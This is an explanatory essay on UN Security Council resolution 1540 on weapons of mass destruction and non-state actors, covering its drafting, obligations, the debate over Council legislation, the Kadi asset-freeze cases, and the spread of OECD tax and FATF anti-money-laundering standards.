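Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, every member except five nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban those weapons for all their members. These treaties bind governments, so a private dealer who buys parts for a weapons programme in one country and ships them through another breaks the law only if one of those countries has made his trade an offence.

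Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, ran a trade of this kind for years. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya with parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Investigators traced the parts through Khan's network to a factory in Malaysia, according to *Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan, 2005). Pakistan then admitted that Khan had been involved in a network that sold nuclear parts to Libya and North Korea, RFE/RL reported.

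There was a legal gap, and it was widest for the nuclear trade, which was Khan's business. In an open debate on 22 April 2004, recorded in the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), Pakistan's ambassador argued that the three treaties already prescribed most of the laws that states needed. He had a point about chemical and biological weapons, because both conventions require members to prohibit the banned activities on their own territory. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such rule for private dealers, and India, Israel and Pakistan had never joined it.

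### From the American proposal to the vote

President George W. Bush asked for a Council resolution in a speech to the General Assembly on 23 September 2003. He wanted every state to make proliferation a crime, adopt strict export controls and secure sensitive materials within its borders. Britain had suggested a Council committee on proliferation to its European Union partners earlier that year. Bush made his proposal before the BBC China was intercepted, but in February 2004 he used the Khan affair to press for quick adoption.

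The five permanent members negotiated among themselves first. A draft circulated in October, and two more followed on 16 and 19 December. The 19 December draft added the words "Acting under Chapter VII" to the paragraphs on national laws and domestic controls, and by January the drafters had extended that wording to every operative paragraph. China agreed to the text only after they dropped a clause on intercepting shipments.

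By the time the ten elected members formally joined the talks in March 2004, the permanent members had largely settled the design. Brazil offered an alternative approach on 8 April and found the sponsors "not really responsive", so it proposed amendments to the existing draft. Only a few of those had been added by the time of the open debate.

Campaign groups had lobbied for that debate, and Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland formally requested it. Thirty-six states from outside the Council asked to take part without a vote, and the president asked speakers to limit themselves to four minutes each. Delegates widely supported the draft's aim but had doubts about its content and implications, according to the United Nations' *Concerns over Draft’s Implications Balanced by Widespread Agreement with Intent*.

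The Council adopted resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004 by fifteen votes to none. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Spain, Romania and the Philippines sponsored it. In the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004), Pakistan's ambassador says that the sponsors had revised the draft three times, which enabled him to vote for it.

The process took seven months, compared with about two days for resolution 1373. But as Datan points out, the drafters in 2001 could borrow from a treaty that all states had been free to negotiate, while those in 2004 had no such text. The General Assembly's talks on a nuclear terrorism convention had stalled, and the Assembly did not adopt one until April 2005.

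### What paragraphs 1 to 3 require

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) first requires governments not to give any form of support to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery.

Paragraph 2 requires each state to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit any non-state actor from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using these weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, assistance and financing. The phrase "in particular for terrorist purposes" gives terrorism as an example, so the laws must also cover a dealer who acts only for money.

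Paragraph 3 covers the weapons and the materials, equipment and technology from which people could make them. States must maintain:

- accounting and security for such items in production, use, storage and transport;
- physical protection, such as guarded sites and locked stores;
- border controls and policing against smuggling and illegal brokering;
- controls on exports, goods in transit and goods moved from one ship to another, with checks on the final user and penalties for violations.

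The export controls must cover services as well as goods, because a bank that finances a shipment or a company that carries it can contribute to proliferation without owning the cargo.

A footnote to the resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. A government employee can therefore be a non-state actor. A state scientist who sells centrifuge designs for private profit, for example, is a non-state actor when he makes the sale, even if the rest of his work is authorized.

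Datan doubts that this definition would have caught Khan, because the lines of authority between his network and the Pakistani state were deliberately blurred. A government that had secretly approved such sales could either claim the seller as its agent or disown him. The word "lawful" helps a little, since secret approval that broke the country's own law would not count. But somebody would have to prove what happened, and the resolution gives nobody the power to investigate. Pakistan said on the day of the vote that it would accept no inspections of its nuclear sites.

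The duties in paragraph 3 depend less on the definition of a non-state actor, because the paragraph requires controls against "proliferation" without naming who spreads the weapons or who receives them. Spain defended that word in the debate because states can also supply weapons. Brazil had wanted narrower terms, such as "non-access" for non-state actors. Pakistan maintained after the vote that the preamble confines the whole resolution to non-state actors.

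Spain's reading fits the wording of paragraph 3 better. Under that reading, a country must control centrifuge parts made in its factories or passing through its ports, whether or not a government backs the seller.

### "Appropriate effective"

The core of the duty in paragraph 2 is that a state's laws must be both "effective" and "appropriate". Effectiveness depends on results, so a law that nobody enforces fails the test. What counts as appropriate depends on the state's circumstances, so a country with one laboratory need not copy the rules of a country with nuclear reactors. The resolution does not specify how a government, or anyone judging it, should weigh these requirements against each other.

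During the debate, Switzerland cited the phrase as an example of wording that was not precise enough. The sponsors defended the freedom it left to governments. France said the Council was setting the goals and leaving each state to choose its penalties, regulations and practical measures. The American representative said after the vote that states could meet the requirements in whatever way best suited their legal systems.

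Paragraph 2 left specific legislation to each state, which helped to win votes. Pakistan accepted the resolution partly for this reason. The adopted paragraph also contains the added phrase "in accordance with their national procedures", which Ahrnens connects with Brazil's request that the drafters respect the independence of national parliaments.

The resolution's wording suits 191 different legal systems, but it makes failure hard to identify. If a state punishes the illegal export of a nerve-gas ingredient with a small fine, its government can call the penalty "appropriate" while a critic says it isn't "effective", and both are using the resolution's own terms. Only extreme cases, such as a state with no law at all, are easy to judge.

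The footnote defining "related materials" has a similar problem. The definition covers items under "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or on national control lists. Supplier groups are often called "arrangements", so a government could read the footnote as bringing those groups' lists into a binding resolution. Pakistan had objected in advance that nobody could impose closed groups' lists on outsiders.

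The text leaves this open because it does not specify to whom an arrangement must be "relevant". When the Council wanted to make supplier lists binding two years later, in resolution 1718 on North Korea, it cited the documents by number. Resolution 1540 contains no such citations, which is a good reason not to read whole lists into it. Its paragraph 6 only calls upon states to develop national control lists when necessary.

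### A small state with a port and a university laboratory

The Philippine ambassador opened the debate by saying that his country had no such weapons, and "nothing to proliferate", but would have the same obligations as countries that made them. A small coastal state in that position might have no weapons programme, but have a container port and a university laboratory that keeps anthrax bacteria for veterinary research.

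The state first needs a criminal law. Any terrorism law it passed after resolution 1373 probably punishes people who fund terrorist acts, but may not cover a broker who sells weapon parts for profit. Parliament therefore has to create offences that do not depend on a terrorist motive. They must cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery, including attempts, assistance and financing. If the state belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, it may already have the chemical offences and need only the others.

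The laboratory needs binding rules on accounting and security. A reasonable law would require it to register its anthrax cultures, record who uses them, lock them away and report losses, and would name an authority to check compliance. The resolution itself requires only that the measures be appropriate and effective. South Africa warned in the debate that controls on dual-use materials, which have both civilian and weapons uses, might reach hospitals, universities, veterinary clinics and agricultural research centres. A sensible law would therefore identify the dangerous organisms and exempt ordinary teaching samples.

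Resolution 1540 mentions radioactive sources only in its preamble, as something most states already protect, so its binding paragraphs probably do not cover a caesium source at the same university. Caesium can contaminate a street if someone spreads it with explosives, but it cannot produce a nuclear explosion.

The port is likely to need the most work. Suppose a container of centrifuge parts arrives on one ship and leaves on another two days later. The state neither makes nor buys the parts, and a customs law written to collect import duties might not cover them. Under paragraph 3, customs officers need legal power to stop and inspect such cargo, and exporters and brokers need rules on licences and final users. The law must also apply to the shipping company and anyone who finances the deal, and set criminal or civil penalties for breaking the export rules.

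Singapore, a much larger port than the one imagined here, already had such a law. Its ambassador told the Council that the Strategic Goods (Control) Act had taken effect in January 2003 and that the authorities had since intercepted several shipments of items that could be used in chemical weapons or missiles.

Customs officers also have to know which goods to stop. Without a list, they would have to judge from a description such as "aluminium tubes" whether a crate's contents could help build a weapon. Paragraph 6 does not oblige the small state to have a list, but effective controls are hard to imagine without one, and copying an existing list takes much less work than writing one. Israel told the Council that its new export controls used lists based on international standards. A state can therefore adopt the supplier groups' choices into its law for practical reasons, even if the resolution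 does not impose them.

The state does not have to join any treaty, and it has no fixed deadline for passing these laws. Paragraph 4 sets a six-month deadline for a first report to the Council's committee, but the Council only "calls upon" states to submit one. If the state lacks lawyers or scanners, it can ask for help, but paragraph 7 only invites richer states to provide it. Britain circulated a detailed draft of its own report as a model, which helped other governments describe their existing laws more than write new ones.

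### What objecting states obtained

The requests below come from the morning debate, the afternoon session in the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting (Resumption 1)* (2004) and the statements after the vote. Malaysia spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries.

| Request | States that made it | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| No duties from treaties a state has not joined | India, Pakistan | References to treaty duties limited to the parties |
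| No change to the existing weapons treaties | Algeria, Brazil | Paragraph 5 protects the three main treaties |
| Disarmament in the operative paragraphs | Germany, Non-Aligned Movement | References in the preamble only |
| A committee with a time limit | Algeria, Egypt | Two years at most |
| No use of Chapter VII, or use for three paragraphs only | Algeria, Brazil, Non-Aligned Movement | Chapter VII covers the whole resolution |
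| Clear lists of controlled items | Peru, South Africa | No list |
| Duties that are provisional | Egypt, Switzerland | No end date |
| Access to national courts for people whose rights are violated | Sweden | No mention |

Article 103 of the Charter would normally put a Council decision above a conflicting treaty. In paragraph 5, however, the Council decided that nobody may interpret the new duties in a way that conflicts with the rights and obligations of parties to the three weapons treaties. A member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that loses access to peaceful nuclear technology because of another state's export controls can therefore still rely on its treaty rights. India and Pakistan had not joined that treaty, so paragraph 5 gave them no protection under it, and the separate assurance about non-parties mattered more to them.

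That assurance went against the wishes of the European Union, which had wanted the Council to ask all states, including non-members, to promote the treaties. Pakistan also welcomed the word "henceforth" in the preamble, which it read as proof that the resolution did not apply to past events. Pakistan had an obvious interest in that reading, because the Khan affair had become public only weeks earlier.

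The disarmament language, absent from the early drafts, was a smaller concession. The sponsors first added a reference to a 1992 Council statement on arms control and disarmament. After the open debate, they added a sentence encouraging states to carry out the disarmament treaties they had joined. Datan suspects that the American and British drafters had expected the demand for this language and left it out at first so they could bargain with it. The inference is plausible, since the added words created no new duty for the nuclear powers.

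Many states also feared that someone would cite the resolution to justify an attack. Britain assured them that enforcement would need a new Council decision, and Germany repeated this after the vote, but the sponsors did not write the assurance into the text. Ahrnens reports that Andrew Semmel, an American State Department official, said later in 2004 that the American plan should include "where necessary the use of force". The resolution does not authorize force, and Britain's reading is the better one, but the states that had asked for the assurance in writing had some reason to do so.

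### The committee's renewals

Governments disagreed about the committee's purpose and lifespan before it was created. Pakistan called it unnecessary and feared it would harass countries. The United States, for different reasons, also resisted any follow-up body until about two weeks before the vote. Canada and the European Union thought the draft's six-month term was too short. The sponsors settled on two years, and Germany hoped the committee and the resolution would both have served their purpose by then.

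In 2006 Brazil wanted the 1540 committee to end because it thought the subject belonged to the General Assembly. Britain considered the resolution vital even without a committee, but thought the committee still had a lot of work to do. The Security Council extended the committee for two years in resolution 1673, for three in resolution 1810 of 2008 and for ten in resolution 1977 of 2011. After the pandemic delayed a full review, the Council made two short extensions in 2021 and 2022.

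Resolution 2663, adopted on 30 November 2022, extended the committee's mandate to 30 November 2032. It requires a comprehensive review after five years and another before the mandate ends, so the next is due in late 2027. The Council originally created the committee for two years, and by the end of the current mandate it will have existed for more than 28 years.

All these renewals apply only to the committee. The duties on states in paragraphs 1 to 3 have no expiry date, although Egypt and Switzerland had asked for them to be provisional. A single permanent member could end the committee in 2032 by vetoing its renewal, as Russia ended the panel of experts on North Korea in 2024. The duties, like those in resolution 1373, would stay in force until the Council decided otherwise.

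## Whether the Security Council may legislate for absent states

When the Council adopted resolution 1540 in 2004, 176 of the UN's 191 members had no vote on it. Even if the Charter allows the Council to bind those states in this way, making the resolution lawful, its legitimacy still depends on whether they have good reason to accept the rule.

To count as legislation, a Council decision must be binding, addressed to all states and not tied to one conflict. Velásquez-Ruiz (2011), in *In the Name of International Peace and Security*, considers resolution 1373 the first clear case and finds that each earlier resolution lacked at least one of these features. The embargo on Rhodesia in 1966 bound all states but concerned a single country. Resolution 1308 of 2000, on HIV and peacekeepers, covered a general subject but created no duties.

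### The legal argument and its objections

The argument that the Council may legislate has three premises:

1. UN members agreed in Article 25 of the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions.
2. A general danger, such as terrorism, can be a "threat to the peace" under Article 39.
3. The measures listed in Article 41 are only examples, so the Council may choose others, including an order to pass laws.

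If all three are true, the Council may impose general duties on every state.

Article 25 cannot prove that the Council has the power to legislate, because it commits members only to decisions made "in accordance with the present Charter". If the Charter doesn't let the Council legislate, members never agreed to obey its legislation. The argument for that power therefore depends on its other two premises. Hou, in *Legitimatizing UN Security Council as Legislator*, cites Judge Owada of the International Court of Justice, who distinguished members' general agreement in Article 25 from specific consent to a particular measure.

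Hou argues that nothing in the Charter shows that the Council cannot be a legislator. This argument is weak, because an international organization has only the powers its members gave it, expressly or by implication. The International Court's 1962 opinion on UN expenses offers a better one. The Court presumed that the UN acts within its powers when its action is appropriate to one of its stated purposes. Objectors can try to rebut this presumption, but the burden is on them.

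Most of the dispute concerns what counts as a "threat to the peace" under Article 39. Matthew Happold argued in 2003 that the Council may act only on specific situations, so it exceeded its powers when it adopted resolution 1373, which imposes general duties without a time limit. On this view, general law is for states to make by treaty. In 2004 Pakistan's ambassador made a related objection, accepting that terrorists might seek weapons of mass destruction but saying that the danger was not imminent and so was not a threat to the peace.

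Eric Rosand, the American official who defended leaving terrorism undefined, replied in 2004 that the Charter's text does not limit the Council to specific situations. He thought it would be a mistake to read that limit into it when the most urgent threats have no borders or end date. In his view, the Charter had evolved to let the Council legislate in some circumstances.

Rosand's argument about the text is stronger, since Article 39 refers to "any threat to the peace". Happold worries about where the power would stop. If a whole category of conduct can be a threat, the Council could also call epidemics or migration threats and write general law on them. Rosand's reading would let the Council decide whether to do so.

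A court has supported the premise about Article 41. Duško Tadić, the first man tried by the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, argued that the Council had no power to create the tribunal. In October 1995 the tribunal's appeals judges rejected his claim, holding that the measures listed in Article 41 are only examples and that any measure taken under it must not involve armed force. But they also said that the UN system has no legislature "in the technical sense of the term", so their decision supports both sides.

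A critic can accept that Article 41 is open-ended and still deny that it covers legislation, because measures such as cutting trade or creating a tribunal respond to a particular crisis. Talmon (2005) observes in *The Security Council as World Legislature* that Council measures usually last until they achieve their purpose, but the fight against terrorism has no end in sight. According to Simon Chesterman's report of a panel of lawyers in New York in November 2004, Georges Abi-Saab similarly argued that the Council can order states to respect a ceasefire line but cannot turn it into a permanent border if the border is contested.

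### Limits on the power

Talmon accepts that the Council can legislate, but only within the Charter and only through measures necessary for peace and security. He also notes that the Council avoids forcing states to join treaties. Even after the 1991 Gulf War, when it imposed severe terms on Iraq, it only "invited" Iraq to ratify the Biological Weapons Convention.

Governments have objected when they thought the Council was changing a treaty. In 2002 it adopted resolution 1422, which gave peacekeepers from states outside the International Criminal Court a year's protection from prosecution there. Canada, New Zealand, Brazil and others criticized it. Scholars still disagreed about what counted as Council legislation. Happold included resolution 1422 and Talmon did not.

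Rosand wanted the Council to adopt safeguards each time it legislated, so that it used the power in ways most states would consider appropriate. At the New York panel, Thomas Franck made the more specific proposal that the Council change its rules of procedure to require it to consult regional groups and groups with special interests before adopting a general resolution.

Tsagourias (2011), in *Security Council Legislation, Article 2(7) of the UN Charter*, doubts that legal limits can stop the UN from expanding its powers and reducing those of its members, because the criteria for those limits are not enforceable and no court has compulsory jurisdiction over such disputes. He instead proposes subsidiarity, a principle that the European Union uses and that he finds in the Charter's protection of domestic jurisdiction. Under this principle, a higher authority acts only when lower ones cannot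 achieve the aim well enough, and it leaves them as much freedom as the aim allows.

Subsidiarity supports a rule on weapons trafficking more strongly than many other rules, because a smuggler can exploit whichever country has the weakest law. It also favours the form of resolution 1540, which sets goals and leaves each parliament to write the law. But the Council would decide whether states had failed, and it is hardly neutral about its own powers. Tsagourias's standard gives other states grounds to criticize the Council but no way to stop it.

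States have some checks on the Council. Chesterman's report mentions the veto and the Council's other voting rules. The General Assembly can censure the Council, ask the International Court for an advisory opinion or use its control of the UN budget. A court can also examine a resolution while deciding a case, as the judges did in the Tadić case. As a last resort, states can refuse to comply.

### What governments have done since

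No international court has ruled on whether resolutions 1373 and 1540 exceeded the Council's powers. The Council has since legislated again, on foreign fighters, airline passenger data and terrorist financing. A 2022 case note, *United Nations Security Council Resolution 2178 (2014)*, still lists the Council's power to adopt "legislative" resolutions as a legal issue, but governments have mostly stopped contesting that power.

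Practice can change how lawyers read the Charter. In the Namibia case, the International Court relied on practice to hold that an abstention is not a veto, although Article 27 seems to say otherwise. Council members had long treated abstentions that way, and UN members had generally accepted this. Supporters of Council legislation can make the same argument from practice. But a state may ban terrorist financing because it wants to, so compliance alone does not prove that the state accepts the Council's power to legislate.

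India has both relied on the Council's lawmaking and objected to it. According to *Anti-Terrorism Resolutions*, its home minister, L.K. Advani, told Parliament in 2002 that resolution 1373 gave India an international duty to pass a new anti-terrorism act. Two years later India objected to the Council's growing legislative role. In 2022, while an elected member of the Council, it chaired the committee that oversees resolution 1373.

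The Council has legislated more narrowly than one might fear from Happold's argument, mostly limiting its binding general duties to terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Resolution 1918 of 2010 called on states to make piracy a crime but did not require it. The view that the Council may never legislate has lost most of its practical force, but this record gives little support to a general power to legislate on any subject.

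### Consent and voice against results

The 2004 debate on weapons of mass destruction was the first time most governments could comment on such a resolution before the vote. Marschik contrasts their acceptance of resolution 1373 with the much more intense reactions to resolution 1540. In the record of the morning session, the UN Security Council's *Non-proliferation of weapons of mass destruction* (2004), few speakers reject the resolution's aim, and most of the disagreement is about who should write the rule.

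India's ambassador objected that the Council wanted both to define the rules and to monitor compliance, and asked "who will monitor the monitors?" He warned that Council legislation under Chapter VII could upset the balance between the Council and the General Assembly. India also thought the committee should include states with relevant expertise from outside the Council. It wanted countries to negotiate export controls, because a few suppliers could use them to deny technology to others. India restated its position in a letter dated 27 April 2004, the day before the vote.

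Pakistan asked whether the Council had any right to prescribe national legislation. It also argued that a body in which five nuclear powers hold vetoes was not the best one to oversee nonproliferation or disarmament. Pakistan had nuclear weapons of its own outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it was defending its own freedom, but its argument did not depend on that interest, because Pakistan would be bound by rules that only the permanent members could veto.

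Algeria's ambassador said the Charter does not authorize the Council to legislate for the world, but accepted that the Council could act exceptionally because the threat was urgent and no binding standards existed. He wanted governments to start negotiating a treaty at the same time. Peru asked that the resolution not reduce countries' ability to make law as equals through treaties. In *Statement by Mr. Danesh-Yazdi on the Draft Resolution on Nonproliferation*, Danesh-Yazdi (2004) warned on Iran's behalf of "far-reaching legal and political implications".

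The sponsors argued mainly that the matter was urgent. Britain said that only the Council could act with the necessary speed and authority, and that the world should not wait for a treaty that might take years or fail. Singapore, which was not a sponsor, agreed that a treaty would be ideal but thought there was no time. Russia said the Council was both entitled and obliged to take binding measures, and cited resolution 984 of 1995 on nuclear security assurances. Resolution 984 was a poor precedent because, as Velásquez-Ruiz points out, it created no obligations for states.

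The treaty route was slow partly because powerful governments had blocked it, and they were now citing its slowness as a reason to use the Council. Pakistan's ambassador reminded the Council that governments had spent eight years negotiating a system to verify the Biological Weapons Convention, only for the result to be "summarily rejected". The United States, now a sponsor of the resolution, had rejected it in 2001. Chile made a similar complaint about states that used the consensus rule to obstruct disarmament talks.

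The sponsors also pointed out that they had met the Non-Aligned Movement and other groups and had changed the draft in response. The Philippines, which became a sponsor, said that "those who are bound should be heard." New Zealand said the resolution would fail without members' support, and that the Council had to dispel any impression that a small group was drafting laws behind closed doors.

But New Zealand also welcomed the fact that the resolution would restrain states that had deliberately stayed outside the main weapons treaties. This is a strong reason for using the Council, because a treaty would not bind a state that refused to join, and that state may be the one that matters most. New Zealand still called the resolution a stopgap and wanted work on a treaty to start. China's ambassador also favoured a global treaty in the longer run, but none has replaced resolution 1540.

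The consultation improved on the 2001 process, but it did not require outsiders' consent. They could ask for changes, and the sponsors could decline and often did. The panel report argues that the legitimacy of the Council's decisions will increasingly depend on whether states took part in making them, and notes that the decisions work only if states comply. If governments comply more readily with rules they consider legitimate, giving them a say would make the rules more effective as well as fairer.

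It is hard to show that the Council's method gets better results. De Wet notes in *The Legitimacy of United Nations Security Council Decisions* that by 2006 governments had frozen about $200 million belonging to people and groups with ties to terrorist networks, but that it was hard to tell how much of this was due to the Council's requirements. India complained in 2004 that repetitive reporting under the terrorism resolutions had brought few results on the ground. Fast adoption is a real advantage because it binds states sooner, but it doesn't show how well they carry out their duties.

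### The Kadi judgments

A person whose assets the Council freezes has a different complaint than an absent government does. In October 2001 a Council committee put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people associated with al-Qaeda and the Taliban. The European Union then froze his assets by regulation. Kadi had no hearing and did not see the evidence against him, so he sued in the EU courts.

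The EU's Court of First Instance ruled against him in September 2005. It held that member states' UN obligations prevailed over EU law and that it could check the Security Council's decision only against *jus cogens*, the few rules of international law that no state may set aside. On the same day it gave a parallel ruling in a case brought by Ahmed Yusuf and the Al Barakaat foundation. De Wet criticizes that ruling for overlooking that the sanctions, first imposed for twelve months, had become indefinite when the Council removed the time limit in January 2002.

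The European Court of Justice overturned the judgment in September 2008. It held that EU courts must review whether every EU regulation respects fundamental rights, including one that carries out a Security Council decision. Kadi had been denied the right to be heard and the right to effective judicial review, so the Court annulled the regulation as it applied to him. It left the freeze in place for three months so that the EU could correct the procedure.

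The Court said it was reviewing the EU regulation and not the Council's resolution, which remained binding in international law. This distinction was legally careful, but it meant that EU governments would breach a UN duty if they unfroze the money and EU law if they kept it frozen without a fair procedure.

The EU gave Kadi a short summary of reasons and kept him on its list. He sued again and won in 2010, and in July 2013 the Court of Justice upheld that judgment because the authorities had not produced evidence to support the allegations. The UN committee had already removed his name in October 2012.

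The Council also created an independent ombudsperson in December 2009 to review requests for removal from the al-Qaeda list. In 2011 it decided that the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name would take effect unless the committee agreed unanimously to keep the name or a member referred the matter to the full Council. Lawsuits like Kadi's were a main reason for these reforms, but the ombudsperson is still not a court.

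Kadi's case concerned a UN list of names, whereas resolution 1373 imposes general duties, and courts can more easily control how these are carried out. In December 2006 the Court of First Instance annulled an EU asset freeze on the People's Mojahedin of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The EU had chosen the name itself, as resolution 1373 allows, so it could not argue that the Council had left it no choice. When Council legislation leaves decisions to national authorities, those authorities must justify them in their own courts.

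### Reopening the club's tax rules

A court can protect a person on a list, but it cannot give a government a vote on a rule that others wrote. Governments that had little say on corporate tax tried to get such a vote by moving the subject to the General Assembly.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has long led the writing of international tax rules. Between 2013 and 2015 it worked with the G20, a group of large economies, on rules to stop companies shifting profits to low-tax countries. In 2016 the OECD opened a wider forum, the Inclusive Framework, to any country that would commit to these rules. Newcomers could take part in later work as formal equals, but they had to accept the rules already written.

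In October 2021, 136 of the forum's 140 members agreed on two reforms. One would let countries tax a share of the largest companies' profits where their customers are. The other would set a minimum tax of 15 per cent on large multinationals. Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka did not join. Many developing countries complained that the rules were complex and would bring them little revenue.

Nigeria, on behalf of the African states, took the matter to the General Assembly in 2022. In November 2023 the Assembly's economic committee voted by 125 to 48, with 9 abstentions, to start work on a UN tax convention. Most OECD members voted against. In December 2024 the full Assembly approved the terms of reference by 119 votes to 9, with 43 abstentions. Many European governments had switched from opposing to abstaining, and most of them stayed in the talks.

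The United States walked out of the first negotiating session in February 2025. The month before, President Trump had declared that the OECD agreement had no force in the United States. In January 2026 the Inclusive Framework agreed on a "side-by-side" arrangement that exempts American-owned groups from the main parts of the global minimum tax, though other countries may still apply minimum taxes to profits earned in their territory. The treaty to reallocate taxing rights over the largest companies missed its 2024 deadline for signature.

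The UN convention was still under negotiation in late 2026. The committee is due to send the Assembly a final text in late 2027, with two protocols, one on taxing cross-border services and one on tax disputes. The convention will bind only the states that ratify it. Outsiders had enough votes to reopen the subject, but they cannot make the United States accept the result, and many of the companies they most want to tax are based there.

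## How the FATF Recommendations came to govern almost every state

Most governments that had no vote on FATF's money-laundering rules adopted them, whereas those with no vote on the OECD's tax rules tried to replace them at the UN. FATF lists 38 countries and territories as members, but more than 200 have committed themselves to its standards. That total is higher than the UN's 193 members because it includes territories with their own banking laws, such as Hong Kong and the British Virgin Islands.

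### From drug money to terrorist financing

The G7 leaders created FATF at their Paris summit in July 1989 because drug traffickers were using ordinary banks to hide their profits. Its first sixteen members were the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other rich countries. In 1990 they issued forty recommendations against laundering drug money.

The group widened the standards several times (FATF 2012, introduction). In 1996 it extended them well beyond drug money. In October 2001 it added eight special recommendations on terrorist financing, and later a ninth on people who carry cash across borders. It revised the original forty again in 2003, took on the financing of weapons proliferation in 2008, and merged everything into the current set of forty in 2012.

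A country that follows the current Recommendations criminalises money laundering and terrorist financing. It prohibits anonymous bank accounts and requires banks to verify who their customers are, including the people who really own or control a company. Banks must keep records and report suspicious transactions to a financial intelligence unit, the government office that analyses the reports. Each country first assesses its own risks and can apply simpler rules where the risks are low.

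FATF admitted more members, including China in 2007, India in 2010 and Indonesia in 2023, but it never opened membership to every state. Other states join one of nine regional bodies, such as the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering or the Caribbean Financial Action Task Force. Members of these bodies promise to apply the FATF standards and to let experts from other states evaluate their compliance. The regional bodies take part in FATF's discussions and help revise the standards, but states that belong only to a regional body have no vote.

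In October 2018, FATF extended its rules to virtual assets such as Bitcoin, and it then expected every state in the network to regulate the companies that trade them.

### The blacklist of 2000 to 2006

FATF used pressure as well as invitations. In February 2000 it published 25 criteria for identifying "non-cooperative countries and territories", and that June it named fifteen, including Russia, Israel, Liechtenstein, the Philippines and several small islands with large offshore banking industries. By September 2001 it had named 23. It told banks in member countries to pay special attention to business with the listed places, and it threatened stronger measures against those that did not change.

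FATF carried out that threat against Nauru, Ukraine and Myanmar. Nauru, a Pacific island with about ten thousand people, had licensed some 400 shell banks, which had no staff or offices there. Nauru abolished them, and FATF took it off the list in October 2005, as Agence Europe's *FATF welcomes UN resolution* (2005) reported. Myanmar was the last to leave the list, a year later.

Every listed government changed its laws enough to satisfy FATF. Russia gained the most, because it came off the list in 2002 and joined FATF in 2003, which gave it a vote on the rules it had just adopted under pressure.

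The method was obviously unfair, because FATF reviewed only places outside its own membership. Many governments represented at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank objected. These two lenders have almost as many member states as the UN, and they wanted assessments to be voluntary, cooperative and the same for everyone. In 2002 they agreed to use the FATF standards, for a one-year trial, in their own reviews of countries' financial systems. FATF agreed not to start another round of blacklisting during the trial, and the lenders made the arrangement permanent in 2004.

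This compromise helped the standard a good deal, because a government that disliked FATF could now be assessed against the same forty recommendations by a lender it belonged to and might need to borrow from. According to FATF, its own reviewers, the IMF and the World Bank all use the same method.

### What the Security Council ordered and what it urged

The Security Council first endorsed the standards on 29 July 2005, in resolution 1617, at a meeting that lasted two minutes (United Nations, 2005). The resolution mainly concerned sanctions on al-Qaeda and the Taliban. As MENAFATF, the regional body for the Middle East and North Africa, correctly notes, the Council "decided" that states should freeze assets and enforce a travel ban and arms embargo, but "strongly urged" them to implement the FATF standards.

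All fifteen Security Council members voted in favour, including China, which did not join FATF until two years later, and the Philippines, which FATF had removed from its blacklist only that February.

Resolution 2462 of 28 March 2019 went further. The Council adopted all of it under Chapter VII, but the duties vary by paragraph.

| Wording | What it covers | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Decides that all States shall" | Make it a serious crime to fund terrorist organizations or individual terrorists for any purpose | Binding |
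| "Demands" | Keep counter-terrorism measures within international law, including human rights law | Binding, on the stronger view |
| "Strongly urges" | Implement the FATF Recommendations | Not binding |
| "Urges" | Assess the country's risks and identify vulnerable industries | Not binding |
| "Calls upon" | Investigate and prosecute terrorist financing more effectively | Probably not binding |
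| "Encourages" | Work with banks and internet companies | Not binding |
| "Welcomes" | FATF's work on virtual assets | Creates no duty |

The binding paragraph of resolution 2462 closed a gap in resolution 1373, which had required states to make it a crime to fund terrorist acts. Someone who paid an Islamic State member's rent, with no attack in mind, might not have committed that crime. Resolution 1373 also required states to prohibit giving money to terrorists, but it did not require them to treat a breach as a serious crime. Resolution 2462 requires them to do so, even if the money can't be linked to a particular attack.

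FATF's Recommendation 5 already covered this wider offence, which is the financing of terrorist organizations and individual terrorists "even in the absence of a link to a specific terrorist act". In *Remarks by FATF President Marshall Billingslea to United Nations Security Council*, Billingslea (2019), who was also a senior United States Treasury official, told the Council that the resolution brought UN obligations into line with Recommendation 5.

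The Council had in effect copied part of a club's standard into law. The paragraph does not mention FATF, so if FATF widens Recommendation 5 again, the UN duty will not change until the Council acts.

Official summaries blur the distinction between what is binding and what is not. FATF's *New UN resolution reaffirms the close collaboration* (2019) describes the resolution as requiring countries to criminalize terrorist financing "in line with" Recommendation 5, which is correct about the content but could suggest that the Recommendation itself had become binding. The United Nations summary reports that the Council "requests" states to create the offence, which makes a binding order sound optional.

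King and Gordon (2020), in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 2462*, were unimpressed by the resolution. Its repeated use of words such as "Reminding" and "Reaffirming" made them suspect that states were not doing what earlier resolutions had urged. Their criticism fits most of the resolution, but not the criminal offence. The offence also shares a problem with resolution 1373, because the Council still did not define a terrorist. A government with a broad definition must now punish anyone who knowingly gives money to the people it covers.

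Seven of the fifteen states that voted for resolution 2462 were not FATF members in their own right: Côte d'Ivoire, the Dominican Republic, Equatorial Guinea, Indonesia, Kuwait, Peru and Poland. Poland's ambassador said that Council resolutions and FATF standards together formed "a tangible universal framework", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution* (2019). The endorsement therefore had some support from outside the FATF, but well over a hundred other non-members had no vote.

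### UN sanctions inside the FATF standards

FATF has also taken rules from the Council. Under Recommendation 6, countries should freeze the assets of everyone on the Council's terrorism lists and of people they designate themselves under resolution 1373. Recommendation 7 applies the same measure to people and companies that the Council has sanctioned over weapons of mass destruction.

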